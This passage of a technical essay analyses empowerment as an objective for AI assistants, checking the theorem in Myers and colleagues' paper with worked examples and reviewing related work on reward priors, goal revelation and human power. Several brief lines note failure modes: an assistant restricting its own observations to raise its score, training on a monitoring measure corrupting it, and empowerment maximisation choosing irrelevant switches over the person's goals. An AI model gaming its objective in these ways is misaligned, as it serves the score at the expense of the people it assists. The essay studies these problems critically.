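where a_t is the human's action and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. The wait is one step with probability 1 − γ, two steps with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on, so when γ is close to 1, s⁺ is usually far in the future. Effective empowerment is the discounted sum

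E = average of Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Suppose a person in a corridor pushes one of three doors at random and stays in the room behind it. Their push carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information about where they end up. If the machine locks one door, the push still carries 1.585 bits, because staying in the corridor is a third distinct outcome. With two doors locked it carries 0.92 bits, and with all three locked it carries none. The measure depends on how well the outcomes reveal the action, not on whether any of them is good.

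Effective empowerment also depends on how predictable the person is. Someone who picks the rooms 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent of the time has an effective empowerment of only 0.33 bits for that step, although all three doors are open. Under the older definition, both people have 1.585 bits. Myers and colleagues treat the reward as random too in their theorem, so a stranger's first pick is hard to predict even if every person is reliable. They also condition on the whole history, and later picks become more predictable as it reveals what the person wants.

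Myers and colleagues picture each action as a point on a probability simplex, given by the chances of each future state after that action. An assistant should spread these points apart. Mutual information is the average distance from the average point to these points, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by how often the person takes each action. Myers and colleagues instead equate it with the largest of these distances, which is correct only in special cases. For the reliable person above, the average is 0.33 bits and the largest distance is about 7.3 bits.

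### Estimating empowerment without a model of the human

The assistant can't compute the probabilities in the formula directly because it doesn't know the human's policy. Instead, it trains neural networks to produce three lists of numbers, called representations. The first describes the current state and both players' actions, the second describes the current state and only the assistant's action, and the third describes a future state.

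Training makes the inner product of two lists large when the future state followed the situation, and small when it came from another moment. With enough data, this product approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the future state is in that situation than in general. Subtracting the product computed without the human's action from the one computed with it gives the log ratio in the definition of mutual information, up to a constant. The assistant uses this difference as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, without ever estimating what the human wants.

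### The assumptions and the theorem

To connect empowerment with reward, Myers and colleagues assume that the human has a reward R drawn from a prior and is Boltzmann-rational with inverse temperature β. They write J for the human's discounted value, averaged over the prior and the starting state.

The skill-coverage assumption gives the prior. For n states, it requires

(R + 1/n) × 1/(1 − γ) ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1)

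The reward has one entry per state and is drawn uniformly from the unit simplex. The prior therefore favours no state over any other, which is why keeping options open might help on average. Myers and colleagues suggest reading the draws as a set of skills, or as a population of people with different aims. They say other priors would need a correction term.

The other assumption, ergodicity, is that for some pair of policies the person has a positive chance of being found in any state at the random later time. Theorem 3.1 then states that for every β > 0 and for γ close enough to 1,

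√E ≤ (β/e) J

where e is about 2.718. Rearranged, it guarantees that J is at least (e/β)√E. If the theorem held, an assistant that raised E would also raise a floor under the human's average reward, without knowing anything about that reward. It would not follow that J itself rises, since J could already be far above the floor.

A guarantee that holds on average also wouldn't protect each individual. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child.

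### The proof

The argument begins with the distant future. As γ approaches 1, s⁺ moves so far ahead that a single action no longer directly affects it. One connection remains. The action is evidence about what the person wants, and what they want affects where they spend their time. The three quantities form a chain,

actions → R → distant future state

so by the data processing inequality, the actions carry at most as much information about the future state as they do about the reward.

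Next comes a lemma about entropy. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person chooses among k options whose values all lie between 0 and 1. If β is small, the values hardly influence the choice, so it stays close to random. In nats, its entropy is at least

ln k − (β/e)²

The information an action carries about the reward is the action's entropy when the reward is unknown minus its entropy when the reward is known. The first entropy is at most ln k, and the lemma limits how far the second can fall below ln k, so the information is at most (β/e)².

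So far nothing connects this ceiling with how well the person does. Myers and colleagues make the connection by multiplying β/e by an expected difference in value, between the actions the person takes and actions taken at random:

information ≤ ( (β/e) × average of [Q(actual actions) − Q(random actions)] )²

Q is the value of a sequence of actions. Under the assumption that all values are non-negative, dropping the random actions can only increase the right side. The expected value of the actual actions is then at most J, and the chain rule for mutual information combines the steps of E into one quantity. Taking square roots gives the theorem.

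In February 2026, the paper's listing showed three versions, the last from January 2025, and no erratum. A reader can repeat the checks below from the definitions with a spreadsheet. They don't come from published criticism.

### Which constant belongs in the reward

Solving the skill-coverage formula for R gives R = (1 − γ)D − 1/n, where D is a uniform draw from the simplex. Each entry of D has mean 1/n, so the mean reward in each state is (1 − γ)/n − 1/n = −γ/n. Yet Myers and colleagues describe the prior as "uniform with zero mean". The table compares the printed formula with two others they might have intended, using three states and a discount factor of 0.9.

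| Version | Reward | Mean reward per state | Possible values of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | (1 − γ)D − 1/n | −0.3 | −3.33 to −2.33 |
| Centred | (1 − γ)(D − 1/n) | 0 | −0.33 to 0.67 |
| Uncentred | (1 − γ)D | 0.033 | 0 to 1 |

The proof requires a mean of zero, which only the centred version has, but it also requires every value to lie between 0 and 1, which only the uncentred version guarantees. Under the printed formula, J is negative whenever γ is above 1 − 1/n. A square root can't be less than a negative number, so the printed theorem fails for every discount factor it covers.

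This is more than a misprint. The three versions differ only by a constant, so a Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically under all of them. E is therefore the same for all three, but J differs. No inequality of this form can hold for every choice of the constant, and the machine could not learn the right constant from any amount of observation.

### One choice between two outcomes

The entropy lemma itself is correct. As β grows, the entropy falls from ln k at a rate of β times the variance of the values under the current choice probabilities. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the total shortfall from ln k is at most β²/8, which is less than β²/e² because e² is about 7.39. Myers and colleagues instead prove the lemma by taking one option worth 1 and the rest worth 0 as the worst case. But with four options and β = 0.5, two options worth 1 and two worth 0 give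 a larger shortfall, 0.030 nats compared with 0.027. Both are below the lemma's limit of 0.034, so this error doesn't affect the result.

The lemma requires the range of the values, which is the gap between the best and worst options. Replacing the range with an expected difference in value causes a problem, because a nearly random chooser gains much less than that gap on average.

The effect appears when a person chooses once between two outcomes worth x and 1 − x. Here x is uniform between 0 and 1, so the pair is a uniform draw from the two-coordinate simplex. Averaging over x gives both the information the choice carries about the reward and the claimed ceiling ((β/e)J)². All entries are in nats.

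| β | Information about the reward | Claimed ceiling, centred | Claimed ceiling, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00042 | 0.0000001 | 0.00035 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.0009 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 7.4 |

At β = 1 the person's average value is 0.579, or 0.079 after centring, which subtracts the 0.5 that a random choice would earn. With the centred value, the claimed ceiling is about 45 times too low. With the uncentred value, the ceiling is high enough at β = 1, but only because it includes the 0.5, which doesn't depend on the person's skill or on what their choice reveals. For β below about 0.58, even the uncentred ceiling is too low.

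Both ceilings hold at β = 10, but neither is informative, because a choice between two options can never carry more than ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Multiplying the average squared range by β²/8 would give a valid ceiling of 0.042 at β = 1.

The proof contains a smaller error for longer sequences. Myers and colleagues give log(K|A|) as the maximum entropy of the actions from step t to step t + K, where |A| is the number of actions. The sequence has K + 1 actions, so the maximum is (K + 1) log |A|. For ten choices between two options (K = 9), the maximum is 10 bits, but the printed expression gives 4.2.

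### Buttons that lead to rooms

A theorem can be true even if a step in its proof fails, so I test the final inequality directly. Suppose there are n rooms and n buttons, and button i takes the person to room i from any room. The person can reach any room at every step, so ergodicity holds.

Because the person can press again at the next step, a poor choice loses them only one step of reward. The difference in value between buttons i and j is γ(1 − γ)(Dᵢ − Dⱼ), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. With three rooms, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, even someone who cares about only one room presses its button just 33.6 per cent of the time. Moving a reward onto the simplex already made a reliable chooser erratic in the three-room example, and the factor 1 − γ has the same effect here, but much more strongly.

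The person is therefore almost random, and we can compute both sides. With probability 1 − γ, s⁺ is the room that the person has just chosen, and otherwise it is a later room that the press hardly affects. One press carries about (n − 1)(1 − γ)²/2 nats about s⁺. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so for γ close to 1

√E ≈ √((n − 1)(1 − γ)/2)

The variance of each entry of D is (n − 1)/(n²(n + 1)), and the centred J comes out at about

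J ≈ β(1 − γ)(n − 1)/(n²(n + 1))

The uncentred J is larger by exactly 1/n. For three rooms and β = 1, the two sides of the theorem are as follows.

| γ | √E | (β/e)J, centred | (β/e)J, uncentred | (β/e)J, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.312 | 0.0017 | 0.124 | −1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.0002 | 0.123 | −12.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.00002 | 0.123 | −122.5 |

With centred rewards, the inequality fails by a larger ratio as the discount factor γ rises, because the left side shrinks like √(1 − γ) and the right side like 1 − γ. According to the theorem, raising γ should have the opposite effect.

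With uncentred rewards, the inequality fails at γ = 0.9 and holds from about γ = 0.985. At γ = 0.999 it guarantees the person an average value of at least 0.086, but their actual average is 0.3334, and they would get 0.3333 by pressing buttons at random. If the machine disconnected the buttons and sent the person to random rooms, E would be zero and J would still be 0.3333, so the inequality would still hold.

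The more rooms there are, the longer the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must be before the bound starts to hold. With 100 rooms and β = 1, it must exceed about 3.7 million steps.

The same pattern appears in any finite world where the effect of each action wears off. As γ approaches 1, E goes to zero whatever the machine does, while the uncentred J goes to 1/n. The theorem then holds for large enough γ, but only because E vanishes and J does not.

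The calculation also shows that the start of the proof misapplies the data processing inequality, which requires the action and the future state to be connected only through the reward. For any γ below 1, they are also connected directly, because the button moves the person. In the three-room case with β = 1 and γ close to 1, a press carries about 36 times as much information about the future state as about the reward. Both amounts go to zero as γ approaches 1, so the inequality between the limits is correct but implies nothing about any particular γ.

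Myers and colleagues could be using a different J. They call it a soft value and describe the person's objective as maximum-entropy, which often means adding 1/β times the entropy of the person's choices to the reward at every step. However, their formula for J has no such term, and their claim that J is at most 1 would rule it out. With the term included, (β/e)J would be about 40 for three rooms at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.1 for √E. The inequality would then hold easily, mainly because the person acts at random.

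### Doors that stay locked

The ergodicity condition also needs stronger wording. As printed, it is stated for *some* pair of policies, but the proof needs it to hold for the policies the two players follow.

Suppose the person starts in a corridor and enters one of two rooms, and the machine then keeps them there forever. The printed condition is satisfied because the machine could have opened the doors. But the effect of the first choice is permanent, and that choice alone contributes ln 2 nats to E, so √E is at least 0.83 for every discount factor γ. At β = 1 and with uncentred rewards, the right side approaches about 0.14, so the inequality fails however close γ is to 1. Requiring the condition to hold for the policies in use would exclude this case.

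### The gridworld and the kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), in two simulated settings. In a small gridworld from Du and colleagues, a human tries to reach a goal square while the assistant moves blocks one step at a time. The original task had two blocks, and Myers and colleagues added versions with five, seven and ten. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

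With two blocks, ESR eventually earned about as much reward as AvE, which Du and colleagues designed for this task, but took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR earned considerably more than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. AvE estimates empowerment by simulating random moves and measuring how widely the resulting states spread, and this gets harder as the number of possible futures grows.

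The other setting was Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The simulated human was a network trained to copy recorded human play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
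| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent. In one example from the Coordination Ring, it waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

The reward-inference column is harder to interpret. The assistant in that column recovered a reward from a learned value function, but it earned only about as much as random moves in two kitchens and much less in the third. ESR beat this way of inferring rewards in these kitchens, but that is little evidence about whether it would beat a method that inferred the reward well.

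These experiments don't test the theorem. The human's reward wasn't drawn from a simplex, and the human in the kitchen copied recorded play instead of following the Boltzmann formula with a known β. The standard discount factor was 0.9, far from the limit in which the theorem is supposed to hold, and Myers and colleagues didn't compare √E with (β/e)J. A good score in the kitchen is therefore evidence for the method but not for the inequality, and the flaws in the proof don't invalidate that score.

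An ablation supports counting empowerment at future steps. The assistant did far worse in the gridworld when it looked only for empowerment at the current step (γ = 0) than with γ = 0.9. Including the assistant's own action in the representations also helped, especially with more blocks. Myers and colleagues note that they did not test the method with real people and that the assistant has to see the human's actions. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to earn a higher score.

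### What the language-model version keeps

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to programming assistants that suggest code as a person types. They keep the definition of effective empowerment but set γ to zero, so that it covers only the next action. The main text doesn't use the simplex prior or Theorem 3.1. Its mathematics rests instead on a much simpler bound:

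I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

A token is a word or piece of a word, and H is entropy. The bound always holds, with no assumptions about rewards or inverse temperatures, because the information one quantity carries about another can't exceed the other's entropy.

Their method, Empower, uses this bound to decide where a suggestion should stop. It starts from a point in a finished program and asks a language model how likely the next stretch of code is, given the code so far. It then selects the longest stretch for which

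−log(probability of the stretch) < η

and trains the assistant to suggest that stretch. As Ellis and colleagues write the rule, η = 0.32 requires a probability above 2^(−0.32), or 80 per cent, and η = 4 requires only about 6 per cent. If the human's next words are predictable, typing them gives the human little influence over the program, so the assistant can type them instead and leave the less obvious choices to the human.

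Ellis and colleagues model the program as text that only grows. If "future text" includes what the person has just typed, it determines the token completely, and the bound becomes an equality. Empowerment then measures only unpredictability, so an arbitrary variable name may count for as much as the choice of algorithm, although only the algorithm affects whether the program works. Inferring low empowerment from low entropy is safer, because the bound guarantees it.

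Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions and tested them on 554 newer problems, with a language model playing the human. Empower raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained to imitate the human's next tokens. Training the assistants required no human ratings or information about whether the attempted solutions were correct.

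In a study, 18 programmers each used both Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. The study used η = 4, chosen after a pilot.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
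| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants had this preference. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.24). Multiplying the averages suggests that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant, so Empower's advantage was that it interrupted people less and left them less to delete.

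The study compared Empower with an untrained model, so it can't show whether the empowerment rule works better than other ways of training an assistant to stop early. In the simulated tests, Empower beat baselines trained on completions of fixed or random length, which is better evidence that choosing the stopping point by predictability helps. Ellis and colleagues used only contest problems and note that everyday code may need a better estimate of what the programmer will type.

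## How the bound changes with the reward prior and scale

The mutual information between a person's reward and their choices doesn't depend on how we write the reward. If we multiply every point of the simplex by 7 and divide β by 7, each person behaves as before, and each choice is just as good a clue to their reward. The same holds for any one-to-one change of coordinates, because mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio of two densities, and the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) contrasts this with differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, which does depend on the coordinates. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. On a scale from 0 to 7, the same number has 2.81 bits, although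 we know just as much about it.

Bounds on information can still change when the reward is written differently, partly because a prior that is uniform in one set of coordinates isn't uniform in another. In the paperclip game, the human's demonstration conveyed 1.39 bits when θ was uniform. We could instead represent each reward as an arrow, with the value of a paperclip along one axis and the value of a staple along the other, and make the arrow's angle uniform between 0 and 90 degrees. The same demonstration then conveys 1.44 bits, because nearly balanced preferences are more common under this prior.

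Rescaling the reward while keeping β fixed changes how reliably the modeled person chooses the better option. Many bounds also depend on the range of possible reward values, so they can't be interpreted until a scale is chosen.

The machine's best estimate also depends on whether error is measured in θ or in the ratio θ/(1 − θ), which is the value of a paperclip relative to a staple. Suppose the human ignores the machine and makes two paperclips, so the machine believes θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1. The average θ is 0.75, which would make a paperclip worth three times as much as a staple. But the average ratio is infinite, because θ can be arbitrarily close to 1.

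### A ceiling from the range of the values

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person chooses once among n outcomes with values v₁, …, vₙ, and let w be the gap between the highest and lowest value. The entropy of the choice is at most ln n when the reward is unknown, so

information ≤ average of [ln n − entropy of the choice, given the reward]

For a single reward with choice probabilities pᵢ and average value v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ, the Boltzmann formula turns the bracket into

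ln Σ pᵢ exp(−β(vᵢ − v̄))

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability theory, limits expressions of this kind. If a random quantity X always stays within an interval of width w, the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(X − its mean)) is at most λ²w²/8. With λ = −β, this gives

information ≤ β²w²/8 nats

If w varies between rewards, we can use the average of w². Adding a constant to the reward does not change w, and multiplying the reward by 7 while dividing β by 7 does not change βw. The bound therefore changes only when behaviour can change. Theorem 3.1 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lacks this property.

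The ceiling is tight for some priors. If the person values half of the outcomes at 1 and the other half at 0, with every such split equally likely, then at β = 1 they choose a good outcome 73.1 per cent of the time. The choice gives 0.111 nats of information, close to the ceiling of 0.125, and both numbers are the same for every even n. The ceiling is useless for people who choose very reliably, because it rises above the general limit of ln n. With ten outcomes, this happens once βw is above 4.3.

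### Three priors for one choice

When β is small, the information depends on the prior mainly through one number. The entropy of a nearly random choice falls short of ln n by about β²/2 times the variance of the values across the outcomes. If the prior also treats all outcomes alike, then

information ≈ β²V/2

where V is the average of that variance over the prior. For the uniform prior on the simplex, V is simply the variance of a single entry, because the entries always average 1/n.

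The table compares this prior with two others whose values also lie between 0 and 1. It includes higher-order terms as well as β²V/2. The ceilings use each prior's own average w², and all information is in nats at β = 1.

| Prior | V | Information, n = 10 | Ceiling, n = 10 | Information, n = 100 | Ceiling, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the simplex | (n − 1)/(n²(n + 1)) | 0.0045 | 0.011 | 0.00005 | 0.00035 |
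| Independent values, each uniform from 0 to 1 | (1 − 1/n)/12 | 0.037 | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest 0 | (n − 1)/n² | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.0097 | 0.125 |

If we knew only that the values lie between 0 and 1, we would have to use the ceiling of 0.125 for all three priors. For the simplex prior, this ceiling is 28 times the true value with ten outcomes and about 2,500 times with a hundred. Using the simplex prior's own ranges reduces these factors to 2.4 and 7.

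On the simplex, the rewards must sum to 1, so they shrink as the number of outcomes n grows. With a hundred outcomes, the person's favourite is worth only 0.052 on average, and at β = 1 they pick it 1.04 per cent of the time, barely above the 1 per cent expected by chance. Independent values don't shrink as n grows, so the information stays near 0.04. When only one outcome is rewarded, it keeps its value of 1 but has more alternatives, and this prior drops from first to second in information.

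Most of these differences disappear if we adjust β to match behaviour, because comparing priors at the same β largely compares how reliably people choose. Each prior treats the outcomes alike, so the information is exactly ln n minus the average entropy of the person's choice. Two populations with the same average entropy therefore reveal the same amount of information, whatever their priors. To match the independent prior at β = 1, people with simplex rewards need a β of about 2.7 with ten outcomes and 24 with a hundred. People with one rewarded outcome need about 0.75 with ten outcomes and 1.6 with a hundred.

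### One good state or one bad state

The priors also differ in which preferences they make likely, and adjusting β does not remove that difference. An optimal person's choices depend only on the direction of the reward from the centre of the simplex. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over the simplex's volume, so it gives more probability to directions in which the simplex extends further.

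The simplex extends furthest towards a corner, where one state is good and the rest are equally bad. The corner is √((n − 1)/n) from the centre. In the opposite direction, where one state is bad and the rest are equally good, the boundary is only 1/√(n(n − 1)) away. The ratio of the distances is n − 1. A narrow cone's volume grows with its length to the power n − 1, the dimension of the simplex, so the ratio of probabilities per unit of direction is

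(n − 1)^(n − 1)

For three rooms the ratio is 4, so rewards within one degree of "only the first room is good" are about four times as likely as rewards within one degree of "only the first room is bad". For ten states the ratio is 9⁹, or about 387 million.

These patterns are extreme cases, but the whole distribution is skewed in the same direction. With ten states, the average reward is 0.1, and the best state is on average 0.193 above it, while the worst is only 0.09 below it. With a hundred states, the gaps are 0.042 and 0.0099.

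At a fixed β, the simplex also limits how strongly a person can avoid something. Someone with β = 7 who cares about only one of ten states picks it 99.2 per cent of the time. If the same person instead dislikes one state and values the other nine equally, the simplex allows a reward gap of at most 1/9, so they still pick the bad state 4.9 per cent of the time, about half the chance rate. A machine that relied on this model would tend to interpret firm avoidance as evidence of a higher β.

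Independent uniform values don't have this bias, because replacing each value v by 1 − v swaps good and bad states without changing the prior.

### Splitting a state in two

A uniform prior also depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the designer counts the two halves of the first room as separate states, although the person doesn't care which half they are in. This increases the number of states from three to four, and with a new uniform prior, the chance that the best state is in the first room rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

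Splitting every room in two treats the rooms alike but changes the scale of the rewards. Suppose the person chooses one of the three rooms and then spends equal time in each half. The value of a room is now the average of two entries from a six-state simplex. At β = 1, the information in one choice falls from 0.029 to 0.004 nats, although the building and the available choices are the same.

Rewards don't add across the two halves of the room the way probabilities do. If both halves are worth 0.3 per step, the room is also worth 0.3 per step. But someone who is in the left half with probability 0.2 and in the right half with probability 0.3 is in the room with probability 0.5. Because probabilities add, a Dirichlet prior over them could handle the split by giving each half a parameter of 1/2, which would leave the distribution of the sum unchanged.

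### A prior that allows for splitting

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use a prior that allows for this difference. They draw each state's reward independently from a Gaussian distribution:

r(s) ~ N(0, 1/b(s))

Here b is a reference distribution over states, so the states' shares sum to 1. With three equal rooms, each share is 1/3 and each reward has variance 3. If each room is split into two equal halves, each half has a share of 1/6 and its reward has variance 6. The room's value is the average of these two independent rewards, so it again has variance 3 and the same distribution as before. If every state's reward had variance 1 instead, splitting the rooms would halve the variance of their values.

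This works only if the halves' shares add up to the room's original share. If we split just the first room and then reset b to 1/4 for all four states, the first room's value has variance 2 and the other rooms' values each have variance 4. So the designer must remember the original division or have some other reason for choosing the shares.

The prior also has a very different scale from the simplex. With a hundred equally weighted states, a reward has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.0099 on the simplex. The same β would therefore make a person almost perfectly reliable under this prior and almost random on the simplex.

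The theorem that Ji and colleagues prove with this prior has no β. It concerns an agent that has learned a set of policies, which they call skills, before it knows the reward. Each skill z leads to its own distribution over future states. A reward is then drawn from the prior, and the agent uses the skill with the highest expected reward. Let J be the average of that highest expected reward, and let I be the mutual information in nats between a randomly chosen skill and the future state. Then

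J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.80

so J is at least about half of I. Unlike Theorem 3.1, this inequality doesn't need a discount factor close to 1. The rewards have a mean of zero, so an agent that ignored the reward would earn nothing on average. J therefore contains only what the agent gains by choosing, and the prior settles which constant belongs in the reward. Doubling every reward would double J without changing I, so the variance in the prior also sets the scale of the bound.

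The proof measures how much each skill's distribution p(s|z) differs from the average distribution p(s), using the list

u_z(s) = (p(s|z) − p(s)) / √b(s)

The best skill does at least as well as the better of a given skill z and a random skill. Both earn zero on average over the prior, so the better of the two earns, on average, half the mean absolute difference between them. That difference is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the length of u_z, so J is at least the length of u_z divided by √(2π). The second half of the proof uses the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ c√x to show that the information is at most c times the root-mean-square length of the lists u_z.

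How close the bound comes depends on the number of outcomes. If each skill leads with certainty to a different room, and we ignore time spent at the start, we can calculate both sides:

| Rooms | Information I | Guaranteed J | Actual J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.28 | 25.1 |

In small simulated environments, Ji and colleagues found that the bound loosened as the number of reachable targets grew and tightened when the agent had more control over which target it reached.

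### When more information means less reward

A lower bound doesn't guarantee that the agent earns more when the information is higher. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting points. From the first, the agent can reach either of two rooms with certainty. From the second, it can aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the intended room only 23 times in 30 and each of the others 7 times in 60. The information is lower from the second starting point (0.39 nats, compared with 0.69 from the first), but the agent earns more, with a J of 0.95 compared with 0.80.

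This reversal depends on the scale of the prior. The example spreads the reference distribution over two rooms in one case and three in the other, so the rewards have variances of 2 and 3. If every room's reward has variance 1, J is 0.564 with two rooms and 0.550 with three, and the reversal disappears. It returns if the agent reaches the intended one of the three rooms 80 per cent of the time, which raises J for three rooms to 0.592 with only 0.46 nats of information. The general point therefore holds, but the published numbers support it only because the two cases use different reward scales.

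The theorem also assumes that the prior is equally uncertain in every direction after the adjustment for b. If it isn't, Ji and colleagues multiply the lower bound by √λ, where λ is the smallest variance in any direction. They show that J can be zero however much information the skills carry. This happens if the rooms always have equal rewards, because then it doesn't matter which one the agent reaches.

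Sometimes this correction is too pessimistic. A Gaussian prior that fixes the sum of the rewards, as the simplex does, has no variance in the direction that raises all rewards by the same amount, so λ is zero and the corrected bound guarantees nothing. But with equal shares b, J is the same as before, because raising all rewards by the same amount never changes which skill is best.

In continuous spaces, finer control can raise the information without limit. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of a million spots within a centimetre of some point. With a discount factor of 0.9, its choice of spot carries 17.9 bits about the future state. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, that choice can change the average reward per step by at most 0.018. Ji and colleagues conclude that their guarantee for finite state spaces doesn't carry over to continuous ones with smooth rewards.

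### Goals in place of rewards

A list of goals avoids the scale of the reward altogether. In Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, the person pursues one of N equally likely goals. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states that follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

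floor from power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information measures how much the person's actions influence later states, but not how much the states influence the actions. Empowerment here is the maximum directed information over all ways of acting.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines individual power as the base-2 logarithm of the sum of C^ζ over all goals. Here C is the probability that the person would reach a goal if they pursued it, usually discounted for delay, and a larger ζ favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

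The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, which relates an observer's error rate to the information available. The observer guesses whichever goal the states satisfy. If people usually reach their goals, these guesses are usually right, so the states must carry a lot of information about the goals.

The prior with one rewarded outcome fits this model. With ten outcomes and β = 1, the person reaches the one they want 23.2 per cent of the time. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, their power is log₂(10 × 0.232) = 1.21 bits. The floor is 0.106 bits, which equals the true information (the 0.073 nats in the table above). The two are equal because the person's mistakes fall evenly on the other nine outcomes, which is the worst case under Fano's inequality. Empowerment is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, about 31 times the true information, because it is calculated for the most informative way of acting and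 leaves out the person's mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as large as empowerment for a single choice by a fully rational person, when each outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. They note that this inequality can fail for people who make mistakes, as it does here.

High empowerment doesn't ensure that a person can reach any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two machines over three steps. The first blocks the way to the person's four possible goals and gives them seven switches unrelated to those goals. It provides 9 bits of empowerment but reveals nothing about the person's goal. The second freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. It reveals all 2 bits about the goal but provides only 3.70 bits of empowerment, so a machine that maximised empowerment would choose the switches.

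Maximising goal revelation can also fail. Suppose the person has two possible goals and reaches the right one 90 per cent of the time, while the other attempts end in a failure that looks the same for both goals. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If the machine swaps the outcomes for the two goals, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person always ends up with the wrong goal or nothing. The floor drops from 0.531 bits to zero because it depends on how often the person reaches the right goal.

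This model has no reward scale, but the way goals are listed raises the same problem as splitting a state. Suppose the three rooms are three goals that the person can always reach, so goal revelation and power are both 1.585 bits. If we replace the first goal with two, reaching the desk and reaching the window, and every visit to the first room achieves both, power rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, although the person can do nothing new. Goal revelation falls to 1.5 bits, because half of the prior probability is now on the first room and a visit there doesn't show which of its two goals the person has.

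Fano's floor doesn't apply to overlapping goals, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a second one. It depends only on the rate at which people achieve the goal they are pursuing and the average number of goals that each sequence of states satisfies. In this example the rate is 1 and the average is 1.5, which gives a floor of log₂(4/1.5) = 1.415 bits. Both statistics could come from a deployed system's logs if the logs recorded which goal each person was pursuing. They recommend using the floor to monitor a system rather than to train it, since training on the measurement would corrupt the measurement.

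A simulation also tested the first lower bound on 50,000 states with five outcomes and eight actions, drawing each action's outcome probabilities uniformly from the simplex. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the lower bound 0.274. Within groups of 50 states, empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for goal revelation and the lower bound. The simulation had no irrelevant switches or swapped outcomes, either of which could greatly reduce this agreement.

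### An unknown environment and a known reward

Harwood and colleagues reverse the usual problem. The observer knows which reward an agent is maximising but not how the environment works, and learns which policy is optimal. For n states and m actions, the prior draws the next-state probabilities for each pair of state and action uniformly from a simplex. The optimal policy then carries exactly

n log₂ m bits

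about the environment. With three rooms and three actions in each, this is 4.75 bits.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of the optimal action and another action in a room produces an equally likely environment with a different optimal policy. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore equally likely to be optimal. Ties have zero probability, so learning the optimal policy identifies one of mⁿ equally likely cases. The result holds for any non-constant reward that depends only on the state, so the reward's scale and additive constant don't matter. The prior doesn't need to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. For any other prior, n log₂ m is still an upper limit.

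The same limit applies when the environment is known and the reward isn't, but the observer may learn far less than the limit allows. In the three-room example, only three of the 27 policies can be optimal, so we gained only 1.585 bits about the reward from watching the person. The observer already knows where each action leads, so the symmetry between actions no longer makes all the policies equally likely.

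The exact result also depends on how finely we divide the world. If we split the three rooms into six half-rooms and keep three actions, the formula gives 9.51 bits instead of 4.75. The new uniform prior lets the same action have unrelated effects in the two halves of a room, so the observer has more to learn.

Harwood and colleagues assume an agent that sees the whole state, has no memory and never randomises. They leave nearly optimal agents to future work, so the result doesn't yet cover a Boltzmann-rational human.

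## How many comparisons or bits it takes to learn a preference

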